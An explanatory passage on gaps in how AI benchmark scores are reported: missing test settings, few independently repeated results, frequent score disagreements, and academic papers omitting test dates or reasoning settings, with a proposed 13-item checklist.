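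Records of published scores often omit basic test settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the temperature or maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. Some of the gaps may come from the databases, since a volunteer who copies a score may not copy the settings.

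Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party, so readers usually have no second score to compare. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. People may be more likely to retest results that look doubtful, so this doesn't mean that half of all scores would change by that much if retested.

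Academic papers have similar gaps. Gringras and Salahshoor examined research that tests language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read gave the date of the test. Among those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Developers can update a model without changing its name, so without the test date a reader may not be able to tell which version produced the score. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and want journals to enforce it.
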